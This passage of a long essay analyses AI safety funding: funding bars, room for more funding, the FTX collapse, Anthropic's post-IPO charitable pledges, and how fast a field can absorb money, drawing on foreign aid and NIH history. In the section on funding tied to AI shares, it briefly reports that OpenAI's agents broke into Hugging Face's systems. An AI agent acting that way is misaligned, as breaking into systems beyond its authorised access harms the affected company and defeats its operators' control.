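He also thought that a twofold change in the bar would rarely change anyone's decision, while a fivefold or tenfold change might. So by his own guess, the longtermist bar had fallen far enough between 2015 and 2021 to matter. People who talked about an overhang were describing a real change, though the word was confusing.

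The bar is much harder to identify in AI safety because there is no agreed equivalent of a cash transfer. Todd suggested looking at recent grants by Coefficient or the LTFF to get a sense of the bar. The weakest of those grants shows what a funder was willing to accept, but how much good it will do is still a guess.

### Room for more funding

GiveWell (2021) defines "room for more funding" as the total cost of the opportunities it has found that meet a given bar. In its example, two malaria projects cost $5 million each and are 8 times as good as cash, and a cash programme could take another $20 million. The same set of projects therefore has room for $10 million if the bar is 8 and $30 million if the bar is 1.

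Whether an organisation could use another $10 million depends on the bar the spending has to meet. Muehlhauser and the SFF recommender disagreed partly because Muehlhauser was applying Coefficient's bar, while the recommender was asking only whether the money would do some good.

A "funding gap" is the amount an organisation would have to raise before it had no more room for funding. *Room for more funding*, an EA reference page, mentions the criticism that it is usually clearer to show how much an organisation would achieve at each level of funding. The criticism is right, because a funder who knows only that the gap is $10 million can't tell whether the next dollar after that would be nearly as useful as the last one or useless.

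Room for more funding is also hard to measure in practice. The basic method in GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* was to build confidence in the whole organisation, check its accounts for warning signs and ask what it would do with more money, though few charities will say they have no use for it.

### Why a funder might hold money back

The example with five projects covers a single year, but Todd meant the bar to apply to every opportunity a funder will face over several decades. Suppose the funder has $50 million for two years and expects two more $10 million projects next year, worth 6 and 4 units. Its best five projects are now worth 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4. It should spend $30 million this year and save $20 million for next year's two projects, for a total of 33 units instead of 27.

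Meanwhile, the funder turns down a project worth 3 despite having $20 million in the bank, because it expects its last dollar, meaning the least valuable dollar it will spend, to go to a project worth 4. To the rejected applicant, this looks like hoarding. The reasoning is sound if the later projects turn up, but if they don't, the funder has delayed useful work for nothing.

In 2021, GiveWell expected to have $560 million but to find only $450 million in grants worth making, even after setting aside up to $100 million for opportunities between 5 and 8 times as good as cash. It decided to keep the other $110 million for later. It believed that good opportunities existed but that its 22 researchers hadn't had time to find them. It also calculated that even if opportunities got 10% worse every year, one 5 times as good as cash would take more than 15 years to become no better than cash.

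Devex (2021) reported a backlash from groups that thought GiveWell's decision to wait sent donors the wrong message. By July 2022 GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it found, partly because markets had fallen and partly because it had found more opportunities than expected. Waiting looks like a good decision in hindsight, but GiveWell could compare the grants it was turning down with a known alternative, which AI safety funders can't do.

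Funders hold back money for other reasons too. Coefficient kept its total giving between $200 million and $300 million a year for several years from 2017 because it wanted to evaluate its progress and hire staff before growing further. Todd thought it unhealthy for an organisation to get all its money from one foundation, and suggested that each should have at least three large foundations funding it. A funder that agrees with him may refuse to cover a whole budget even when all of it would meet the funder's standard for grants.

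Expecting more money later can also make a funder spend faster. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient did this mainly because it expected much more money later, from Good Ventures and others. If a lot of money is coming, the last dollar will buy less, so a grant that looked too weak a year ago may now be good enough.

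Coefficient therefore halved its bar for global health, so a grant that saves a year of healthy life for $100 now qualifies. This bar doesn't apply to its AI safety grants. Coefficient admitted that the future money might never arrive, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes similar uncertainty about the wealth of Anthropic's staff.

Last-dollar reasoning also affects how funders divide the work between them. Coefficient's new bar equals about 4.5 times cash on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's was 6 times cash. When two funders' bars differ, the same money does more good if it moves from the funder with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar. Coefficient gave this as the most important reason for sending so much of its extra money to GiveWell.

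By the same logic, small donors' gifts are not pointless, as some donors had worried. If someone gives $1,000 to a group that Coefficient also supports, either the group has $1,000 more, or Coefficient gives it $1,000 less and spends that money elsewhere. In both cases the gift does about as much good as Coefficient's own last $1,000.

### What the word is still good for

Matt Boyd, commenting on Todd's essay, described how New Zealand's medicines agency ranks drugs by cost-effectiveness and pays for them in order until its budget runs out. He suggested that an overhang is the money left once the agency has funded everything worth doing. Todd objected that "worth doing" is arbitrary, because a funder that runs out of projects worth 10 units per dollar can move on to those worth 1, then 0.1, and so on forever.

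Boyd replied that this is true in theory, but that any real list contains only the few things somebody has investigated. Once those have funding, the sensible next step is to pay for more investigation. In AI safety, Boyd's argument is the stronger one. A funder can't move down to a project worth 0.1 if nobody has proposed one, and spending more on whatever is available may do harm.

The bar also doesn't measure how quickly the value of projects falls below it. Two fields could each have $20 million and a bar of 8, but in one the next three projects are worth 7 each, while in the other the next project is worth 1 and there is nothing after it. Another $10 million would do seven times as much good in the first field. "Overhang" is a reasonable name for the second field's situation, where the value of money drops sharply just below the bar.

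Global health seems more like the first field. Coefficient believes the value of extra money falls more slowly at GiveWell than in the rest of its own global health work. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell gave $418 million in 2025 and may reach $1 billion in 2026. GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 to 6, but estimates that this added only about $90 million in grants. Much of the rest of the increase probably comes from finding more and larger opportunities, with a research team that doubled in two years. Todd thought returns probably diminished faster in longtermist work.

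In *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, explained why the drop can be so steep. He pictured longtermist work as depending on two streams, one of people who want to do projects and one of money to fund them. When the streams are roughly equal, more of either produces more work. When there is far more money than people, extra money may raise salaries but hardly changes how many people have jobs. Each extra person with a good project, however, can usually get funding without displacing anyone.

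Another commenter, Max Clarke, added that this depends on where employers set their hiring standard, since a thousand new applicants below it won't reduce the overhang. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and said that whether someone meets the standard depends partly on how much they know about the field and whether they find the right role.

In the comments on Todd's essay, Cotton-Barratt also separated two questions that the bar combines. The first is how much more work a dollar would produce if a funder spent it now, which he thought was close to none for some important longtermist work in 2022. The second is how much the dollar is worth overall. He thought it would be badly wrong to call it worthless, because the funder could save it until there were more people to pay. That is a good reason not to worry much about an overhang, unless transformative AI is likely to arrive before those people are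 available.

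## Pledged wealth and spendable money: FTX in 2022, Anthropic in 2026

A funder can save only money it already has. Much of what people count in a funding overhang is unsold shares or promises to give some of them away. More than a third of Todd's $46.1 billion total in 2021 was the paper wealth of FTX's founders.

A hypothetical founder owns shares worth $100 million at the latest price. She pledges 80% of them to charity, and newspapers report an $80 million gift. She can't sell for a year, and by then the price has halved, so the pledge is worth $40 million. She moves the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity and pays it out whenever the donor likes. In the first year she approves $4 million in grants. Someone who compares the $80 million with the number of good projects will see a huge overhang, even though only $4 million is available to applicants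 that year.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with Sam Bankman-Fried's money. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Some of this was for pandemics and other threats to the long-term future, but it was still a lot compared with existing AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving spent a little over $70 million on AI safety in 2022.

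The fund held an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. It also signed up more than 100 regrantors, people who are given a budget to make grants on their own judgement. By the end of June it had announced 262 grants and investments, roughly two a day since it opened, worth about $132 million in total.

The fund had not paid all of these commitments when FTX collapsed in November. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had approved.

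Even grantees who had received their money might have had to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes sue to recover payments it made beforehand, which is called a clawback. According to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, some organisations didn't want to spend their FTX money for this reason. Other funders covered some, but not all, of the missing grants.

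The same commenter thought FTX had made the field grow quickly, because plentiful money and a low bar for funding encouraged people to start projects. Some of these projects probably shouldn't have been funded, and others were very good but came from people who had lacked connections or skill at writing proposals. Most of the people stayed in the field after the money disappeared.

This can leave applicants worse off than if the money had never come. Suppose a fund can pay for 100 projects a year and 300 people apply, so it accepts one in three. A rich new funder arrives, the number of applicants doubles to 600, and then the new funder goes bankrupt. The original fund has as much money as before but can now accept only one applicant in six. People who gave up secure jobs during the boom then face a higher bar than applicants did before it.

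### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 Wentworth wrote that funders had gone from a surplus of money to a shortage within a month or two. For years grantmakers had told him they had money left after funding everything they found promising. Now Lightspeed Grants, a funding round for projects of this kind, had far more promising applications than it could afford to fund, and the LTFF was short of money too. Wentworth wasn't a grantmaker and was mostly passing on what he had heard, but the LTFF's own figures support his account.

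LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), explained the shortage in an appeal to donors. The fund wanted to grant $1 million a month, about its 2022 rate. Including $200,000 for running costs, it needed $6.2 million over six months. It expected about $700,000 from individuals, and Coefficient had agreed to add $2 for each $1, bringing the total to $2.1 million. This left a gap of $4.1 million, two thirds of the budget.

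Zhang blamed the fall in donations largely on the FTX crash and the larger funding gaps it had left at other organisations, and partly on weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies. The shortage also had a cause unrelated to markets. Coefficient, which had provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, was replacing its guaranteed grants with the matching offer, partly because both sides wanted more distance from each other.

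The shortage affected which projects got money. The LTFF raised its bar for funding twice after November 2022, first because the whole field had less money and then because it was worried about running out of cash. At one point it had $1.8 million, some of it already promised to grantees. Lawrence Chan, who was evaluating AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to support between a third and a half of the projects he looked at, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. Some of the applicants waiting had just finished the MATS training programme and needed money to continue their research. Their applications were better than usual, and they couldn't wait long.

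By September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million from donors, or $3.3 million with Coefficient's match. Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, though it could still have made good grants with more. But the match didn't bring much new money into the field. Coefficient said in the *EA Funds organisational update* that it would probably have spent its contribution on other grants meant to protect the long-term future.

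"Funding-limited" was also truer of small projects than of the field as a whole. Another commenter on Wentworth's post compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022:

| Funder | Grants | Total | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 53 | Over $70 million | $239,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 135 | About $5 million | $19,000 |

Coefficient's staff had told people at a conference that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. But Coefficient had also announced a higher bar for grants after FTX collapsed, because there was less money overall. It was probably short of both grantmakers and money, in that each remaining dollar had become more valuable and nobody had time to look for better uses of it. A researcher who needed $19,000 depended mainly on the LTFF and gained little from the wealth behind Coefficient.

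Wentworth didn't know whether the shortage would last, and he warned that anyone who chose a career in earning to give because of it would be betting that it would. That bet would have done badly. Three years later the field had many more funders, and the LTFF's managers were closing the fund and moving most of its balance to Lightcone Commons, a new funding programme. *Closing the LTFF* puts the Commons' first round at $15 million to $25 million, more than the LTFF paid out in all of 2022, with further rounds about every three months. Money had gone from plentiful to scarce and back in about four years.

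### What Anthropic's people have promised

The new optimism is mostly about AI companies. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares when it went public in November, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, examined the charitable promises attached to the company.

| Source of money | Value | What could delay or prevent giving |
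|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The pledges aren't binding, and the founders can't sell all their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Most staff can't sell for up to 180 days, and donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out |

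The seven founders' pledges are the largest amount and the least certain. In its securities filing, Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, so a charity couldn't sue if the founders changed their minds. The founders haven't settled how much they will give, to whom, or when. They may well keep their word, since they promised publicly and had talked about giving long before they were rich.

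The Public Benefit Fund is firmer, because Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into it. Anthropic still controls the fund, which is a limited liability company it wholly owns. US law generally requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets each year, but doesn't require this of a company. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this structure for flexibility between different forms of giving. Its board may add another 2% of Anthropic to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. If that baseline is the $83 listing price, as reported, the next addition becomes possible at about $124.50 a share.

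Employees' money will probably reach charities before the founders' money does. About half the staff take part in the donation programme, and Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, adding three for each share from longer-serving employees and one for each share from newer employees. Most shareholders are under a lock-up, which stops insiders from selling soon after a company lists. It lasts until about mid-May 2027, though it could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up can last until November 2027, though they can sell some of their shares from around May. The Associated Press reported that charities aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

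For someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years, these dates matter as much as the amounts. If a founder sells shares in November 2027, and a new research group then needs six months to get a grant and a year to hire, the group will be fully staffed in May 2029.

Meanwhile the value of the promises changes every day. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, and within about a week they had fallen as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They then recovered sharply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a price of $119.68 during trading on 3 December. Multiplying the same holdings by each price gives:

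| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, listing price | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| $73.85, low in the week of 23 November | $63 billion | $100 billion |
| $106.45, close on 30 November | $90 billion | $144 billion |
| $119.68, during 3 December | $101 billion | $161 billion |

Between the low and 3 December, the two together gained about $100 billion, more than 50 times what Manifund expects its thirteen funders to give to AI safety in 2026. The gain came from rising share prices, not from any greater willingness to give. The shares rose another 4.1% on 4 December, to a record close, according to *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 新浪财经.

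### How much of it might go to AI safety

The best-known estimate of what AI wealth could mean for charity as a whole comes from Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, projected an extra $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. She published it in May, before Anthropic listed, and called it "napkin math". The calculation goes as follows:

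1. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
2. Anthropic's founders own roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and have pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
3. Anthropic's employees will have about $60 billion to give, including the company's match.
4. These add up to $370 billion. If donors want to give away 10% a year, that is $37 billion.

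For the upper figure, she assumed that both companies would double in value and that donors would give 15% a year. That comes to $111 billion, which she rounded down to about $100 billion.

The assets in her estimate have held up fairly well. The listing put the founders' pledges at $112 billion. That figure implies that they own closer to 9% of the company than 13%, but the company's much higher valuation made up for the smaller stake. Ransohoff also couldn't include the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist yet. The OpenAI stake is harder to check. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at about $130 billion, but that implies a valuation of only $500 billion and is probably out of date.

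The 10% spending rate has much weaker support. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Those are averages for donors who have already set the money aside, but most of this wealth belongs to people and companies that have only just begun to give or haven't begun. At 3% a year, the rate EA leaders thought right in 2020, the same $370 billion would produce $11 billion a year. Ransohoff expected spending to fall short if donors couldn't find enough projects they liked, and warned that the companies could run into trouble as FTX had.

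Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more sceptical. Its author, who works in philanthropy, has heard similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and doubts that AI money will be as transformative as people think. Past hype is weak evidence about this money, but it is a good reason to wait for actual grants before trusting an estimate of yearly giving.

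None of these figures is a forecast for AI safety. If 1% of $37 billion went to the field, that would be $370 million a year, about a fifth of Manifund's total for 2026. A 5% share would double the field's funding, and a 10% share would triple it. Nobody has published a figure that would justify choosing between these shares, though the founders' interest in AI risk may make 10% seem plausible.

Anthropic's own announcements point mostly to causes other than AI safety. The company said its Public Benefit Fund might, for example, work on the effects of AI on jobs, and might give money directly to particular groups of people. It also said that most of its AI safety research is done in-house. Outside the fund, Canelakes lists $200 million for work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The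 closest item to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so similar campaigns would need money from elsewhere.

Employees and founders may choose very differently from the company. Many have ties to effective altruism, but that movement also covers global health and farm animal welfare.

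### When funding depends on AI shares

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Most of Coefficient's existing money comes from Facebook wealth, so the grant didn't require a boom in AI shares. But Coefficient's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

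Such money could vanish just when the field has come to rely on it. A crash would matter less if it meant that AI had stalled, but share prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous AI is. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the Nasdaq index by 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The risk from AI probably did not halve in those six weeks. Higher interest rates could lower share prices while models kept improving. So could a price war between AI companies, which would cut their profits and give more people access to more powerful AI.

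The worst case for AI safety is probably a crash that follows a serious accident or a new law. Governments would suddenly want advice and independent testing just when the donors who fund the people able to provide them had lost much of their wealth.

A donor who cares mainly about AI risk does, however, have some reason to keep AI shares. If AI progresses very quickly and the companies make enormous profits, the shares should rise, and the donor would have more money when safety work matters most. A foundation that held only government bonds would have steadier assets but less to spend in that situation. Keeping the shares helps only if the donor can sell them and spend the money in time, and a lock-up or a slow grant process could outlast the period when the money is useful.

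A single company's share price doesn't always move with the market either. On 4 December, Nvidia fell by more than 7% while Anthropic rose. Sina Finance (新浪财经) attributed the rise partly to Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100, which makes index funds buy its shares. That buying is unrelated to the need for safety research.

Anthropic also differs from FTX in ways that matter to grantees. FTX had been using its customers' deposits, and almost all of Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared within days. Anthropic has a public share price, sells products to businesses and has thousands of potential donors. A 50% fall in the share price would be painful, but would still leave donors with a large sum. Money from shares sold on a stock exchange should also carry much less risk of a clawback. A collapse like the one in November 2022 is unlikely, but it seems quite possible that donors will feel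 poorer and delay their gifts while people keep applying, as happened in 2023.

Owning AI shares could also affect what donors support. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic stock loses money if a campaign slows AI development. Many such donors may fund the campaign anyway, but a field with few other funders would have to trust them to do so.

### What a grantee can do

Suppose a research group has ten staff, costs $2 million a year and has $2 million in the bank. It hears that its funding may soon double, or may disappear. If it hires ten more people straight away and the money never comes, its savings will run out in about six months, and all twenty people will need new jobs. If it stays at ten, it has a year to find another funder, but the ten new people will start later if the money does come.

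The group can reduce that loss with little effort by interviewing candidates, agreeing on plans and finding an office before it has the grant, then making offers once the money arrives. It can also hire in stages, starting with a manager who would be useful even if the group stayed small. While the money is only pledged, it should avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a five-year lease or asking someone to move countries.

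A signed agreement is better than a pledge, and cash in the bank is better than either. After FTX, it is also reasonable to ask where a donor's money comes from and whether anybody could reclaim it. Having several funders helps, but less if their wealth is all in the same industry. The LTFF had many individual donors in 2023, but their donations fell together when technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell.

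A commenter from FAR, an AI safety research organisation, admitted under Wentworth's post that groups had kept spending as if money were still plentiful. He suggested moving cash from accounts that paid no interest to government money market funds that paid about 5%. For the group with $2 million, that would bring in up to $100,000 a year, or half the cost of an employee. He also suggested bargaining harder with suppliers and using fewer private offices, though another commenter objected that researchers in open-plan offices may get less done.

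Applicants may have to change how much they ask for. Before 2023, grantmakers used to tell Wentworth that people asked for too little. During the shortage, he thought a smaller request might have a better chance. An application with two budgets, one for a minimum version and one for expansion, would suit either situation.

Leaving all of this to grantees would be unfair, because a large foundation can survive a bad year much more easily than a group of ten people. A funder that wants people to leave secure jobs could pay two years of costs in advance. It could also promise a final grant to cover the wind-down if it stops its support, as Coefficient has done for some organisations. Either would tie up money that could have gone to other projects, but a foundation with more money than it can currently spend would give up little.

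## Absorptive capacity: what limits how fast a field can use money

Two years of advance funding would protect a research group from a crash in AI shares, but the group would still have to find more researchers before it could grow. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an article prompted by Ransohoff's estimate, the money will arrive "faster than anyone can currently absorb".

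A field's absorptive capacity is the rate at which it can take in money before the value of each further dollar falls below the funding bar. Because it is a rate, a field that can use $100 million a year well could use $1 billion over ten years, but would probably waste much of that sum if it had to spend it all next year.

### An idea from development economics

The term "absorptive capacity" comes from debates about foreign aid in the 1950s and 1960s, when rich countries wanted to know how much capital poor countries could use. Rosenstein-Rodan, in *La ayuda internacional a los países subdesarrollados*, proposed an aid programme for 1961 to 1976 based on estimates of how much each country could absorb and repay.

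In *Absorptive Capacity*, Adler (1965) of the World Bank complained that people used the term as though everyone agreed on its meaning. He defined it as the amount a country can invest at an acceptable rate of return while the supply of "co-operant factors" stays the same. These factors, such as engineers, skilled workers and managers, make capital useful.

Under this definition, absorptive capacity usually has no fixed ceiling, because an investor who accepts a lower return will find more projects, as will a funder who sets a lower bar. Adler thought the next few projects in a poor country might pay very well, but that returns then fell faster than in rich countries because skilled people were scarce. *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018) states the general idea that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises.

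Capacity also grows with time. In the short run, a country can fund only projects that are ready to start. Within three or four years it can finish designing others and find some of the people it lacks, and eventually it can train more engineers. Similarly, an AI safety funder can pay this month for a plan that already has a team, while a project without a founder may need a year or more to be ready.

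Adler also criticised a common excuse for weak projects, that they would train workers or help other industries. He thought the training belonged in the original calculation. A project is good if its lifetime return is acceptable with the training counted. Otherwise, the country should usually spend the money directly on whatever is scarce. This is a good test for AI safety grants that funders defend by saying they "build the field". Funders should compare a mediocre project that trains five researchers with a training programme that costs the same.

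Management researchers use "absorptive capacity" differently, to mean a firm's ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, learn it and apply it. A laboratory can be excellent at this and still have no good use for another $10 million.

### Which parts can grow quickly

Adler pointed out that a country might run out of good highway projects because its planning office had too few engineers, while irrigation could still use more money. AI safety has bottlenecks of this kind too, and money loosens some of them much faster than others. A rough breakdown looks like this:

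| What the field needs | What money can do within months | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hire people who already have the skills | Teach newcomers to choose good problems |
| Mentors | Pay experienced researchers to supervise more | Turn new researchers into good supervisors |
| Managers | Recruit from companies and other charities | Teach them the field and win the staff's trust |
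| Founders | Cover a salary and a pilot project | Find people who have a good idea and can run an organisation |
| Evaluators | Pay outside experts for part-time reviews | Learn from how past grants turned out |
| Computing power | Buy it | Build more, if there is a shortage |

Mentors, for example, take years to train. Suppose a training programme has 20 mentors, who each supervise three researchers a year. If its budget doubles, it can offer 120 stipends, but only 60 researchers will get proper supervision. If one graduate in ten becomes a good mentor three years after finishing, the programme gains no mentors from its own graduates for the first four years and about six a year after that, so it doesn't reach the 40 it needs until the eighth year. It could grow much faster by paying researchers at companies and universities to supervise, if enough of them agreed.

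Recruiting from outside can greatly increase how much money a field can use. Adler thought oil companies might be able to invest without limit in uninhabited parts of the Sahara if they could bring in everything they needed. AI safety organisations can bring in engineers, lawyers and managers from much larger industries. But Adler doubted that anyone could teach management systematically, and he noted that only enterprises above a certain size could afford foreign managers. A research group of five has the same problem, because an experienced executive might cost as much as two of its researchers.

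Computing power is the easiest item in the table to buy. It lets existing researchers run bigger experiments, and AI models that write code can save them time. But people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, so a group that already has all the computing power it can use gains little from more.

### Why twice the budget may not buy twice the work

The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a firm's experienced managers limit how fast it can grow. Only people who know the firm can plan its expansion and show newcomers how it works, so hiring more managers doesn't immediately raise the limit. Kor and Mahoney (2004) describe managerial and technical talent as the bottleneck in her theory. A firm can still become very large despite this bottleneck if it has enough time.

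*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains that, if Penrose is right, firms that grow quickly one year should tend to slow down the next, because their experienced managers have to deal with a more complicated business while looking after the new managers. A few studies have found this slowdown.

When a group grows quickly, hiring can take up as much research time as the new staff add that year. As an invented example, suppose a group has ten researchers, and hiring n people in one year takes n²/10 researcher-years of interviews, training and reorganisation. Hiring two people takes 0.4 researcher-years, but hiring ten takes ten. If the group doubles to twenty at the start of the year, it gets 20 − 10 = 10 researcher-years of useful work that year, the same as it got before on half the budget.

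Over two years the picture changes. The group would get 20 researcher-years of work if it hired nobody. Otherwise it would get:

| New hires | All in the first year | Half in each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28.4 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 14 | 28.4 | 31.2 |

Hiring everyone straight away is better for a small expansion, because waiting also means less work gets done, but in a large expansion the disruption outweighs the time gained.

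In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Freeman and Van Reenen use the same kind of cost curve for research. They think opening five new laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one, and they cite studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other investment. They conclude that funding should rise slowly. But in the example above, the best speed depends on how much the group loses by waiting, and a funder who expects transformative AI soon will think the group loses a lot.

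Rushing can also make people learn less from their experience. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) lists "time compression diseconomies" among the reasons it is hard for a firm to copy what a rival has built up. The idea is that a firm that tries to gain ten years of experience in two will learn less than one that takes the full ten.

*The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. Clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, and the association was stronger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Other differences between fast-growing and slow-growing clinics could explain some of this. If haste was the cause, it should worry AI safety funders, since research on a new problem is more like a complex case than a routine one. Failures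 are probably also slower to show in AI safety research than in fertility clinics, which find out within months whether a treatment worked.

### When governments spent quickly

The oldest evidence comes from foreign aid, but it is less clear than the theory. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that capital earned at least twice as much in poor countries as in rich ones, perhaps 14% a year against 7%. These are average returns on existing capital, so they don't show what the next billion dollars would earn. Comparing countries that received different amounts of aid is also difficult, because donors may send more to countries in trouble or to countries they expect to do well.

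Governments sometimes fail to spend development funding at all. Semafor's *AI billionaires could drive African aid surge* reports that Félix Tshisekedi, the president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said his country had failed to use $8.3 billion that its development partners had committed to public projects. He blamed administrative delays and poor management. The economist Evsey Domar wrote in 1966 that development was "essentially not a capital but a human problem", a line Boianovsky quotes in a history of the subject.

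But outside money can also raise the amount a country can absorb. Aru (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Foreign Aid on Economic Growth and Development*, describes theories in which aid fills gaps in a country's savings and foreign exchange. Hollis Chenery, who helped develop these theories, found that countries with foreign capital and aid generally needed less new capital per unit of extra output than countries that relied on their own savings, according to Adler. Foreign currency could buy machines and advice unavailable at home.

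Medical research is a closer match for AI safety, because most of the money pays for skilled people. Between 1998 and 2003 the American government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. Freeman and Van Reenen calculate that the budget rose 76% after inflation, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Then growth almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

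The effect on applicants was harsh. Adding together the first-time and experienced applicants in Freeman and Van Reenen's data for the standard NIH grant to an individual researcher gives:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 31% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% |

In 2006 the NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget had almost doubled. One reason is that grants had become larger. Another is that they last several years, so a funder has already promised most of each year's budget.

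Suppose a funder spends $400 million a year on four-year grants, and a quarter of them end each year, freeing $100 million for new ones. If its budget doubles to $800 million and stays there, it has $500 million for new grants in the first year but only $100 million in the second. Anyone who trained for a research career because of the first year's funding will find a fifth as much money available for new grants.

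Postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate and work on temporary contracts, bore much of the burden of the NIH slowdown. In the 1970s about three quarters of them went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20% to 30% could expect to by the 2000s. Universities had also planned for growth that never came. MPR News' *US science suffering from booms and busts in funding* (2014) reports that they had expanded their laboratory space by 50% in a decade.

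It is harder to say how much extra science the money bought. Freeman and Van Reenen cite data showing that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, in which winning had only a small effect on publications. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the quality of the papers may have changed.

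Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, compared biomedical postdocs surveyed in 1995, 2001 and 2003. With more funding, postdocs stayed in temporary jobs for longer but didn't publish significantly more papers each, except for permanent residents from abroad.

This is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because the survey counted papers from the previous five years, so the 2001 answers went back to 1996, before the budget began to double. And if the number of postdocs grew while each published as much as before, postdocs as a group published more. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, find that increases in the number of postdocs are associated with higher research productivity in a range of disciplines, although they agree that the doubling worsened postdocs' working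 conditions. The NIH money probably paid for extra research, but none of these studies shows that it came close to doubling the amount of research.

Part of the money in a research boom goes into higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to show that government research spending significantly raised scientists' salaries. Most research money pays salaries, and the number of scientists changes little in the short run, so employers bid against each other for the same people. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

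The pattern of pay rises supports his explanation. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about his work, defence spending greatly raised the pay of aeronautical and electrical engineers, while civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise.

If a field's budget rises by half and wages rise by 20%, it can pay for only 25% more researchers. The field can lose even more if a new grant lets one laboratory hire from another, which then has to replace the person or do less. Goolsbee found that government money crowds out private research in this way. Higher pay isn't entirely wasted, because it should draw more people into the field, but that may take years.

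NIH funding rose quickly and then suddenly stopped growing, and much of the hardship came from the sudden stop. The case therefore supports steady funding at least as strongly as it supports slow growth.

### Charities that absorbed large gifts

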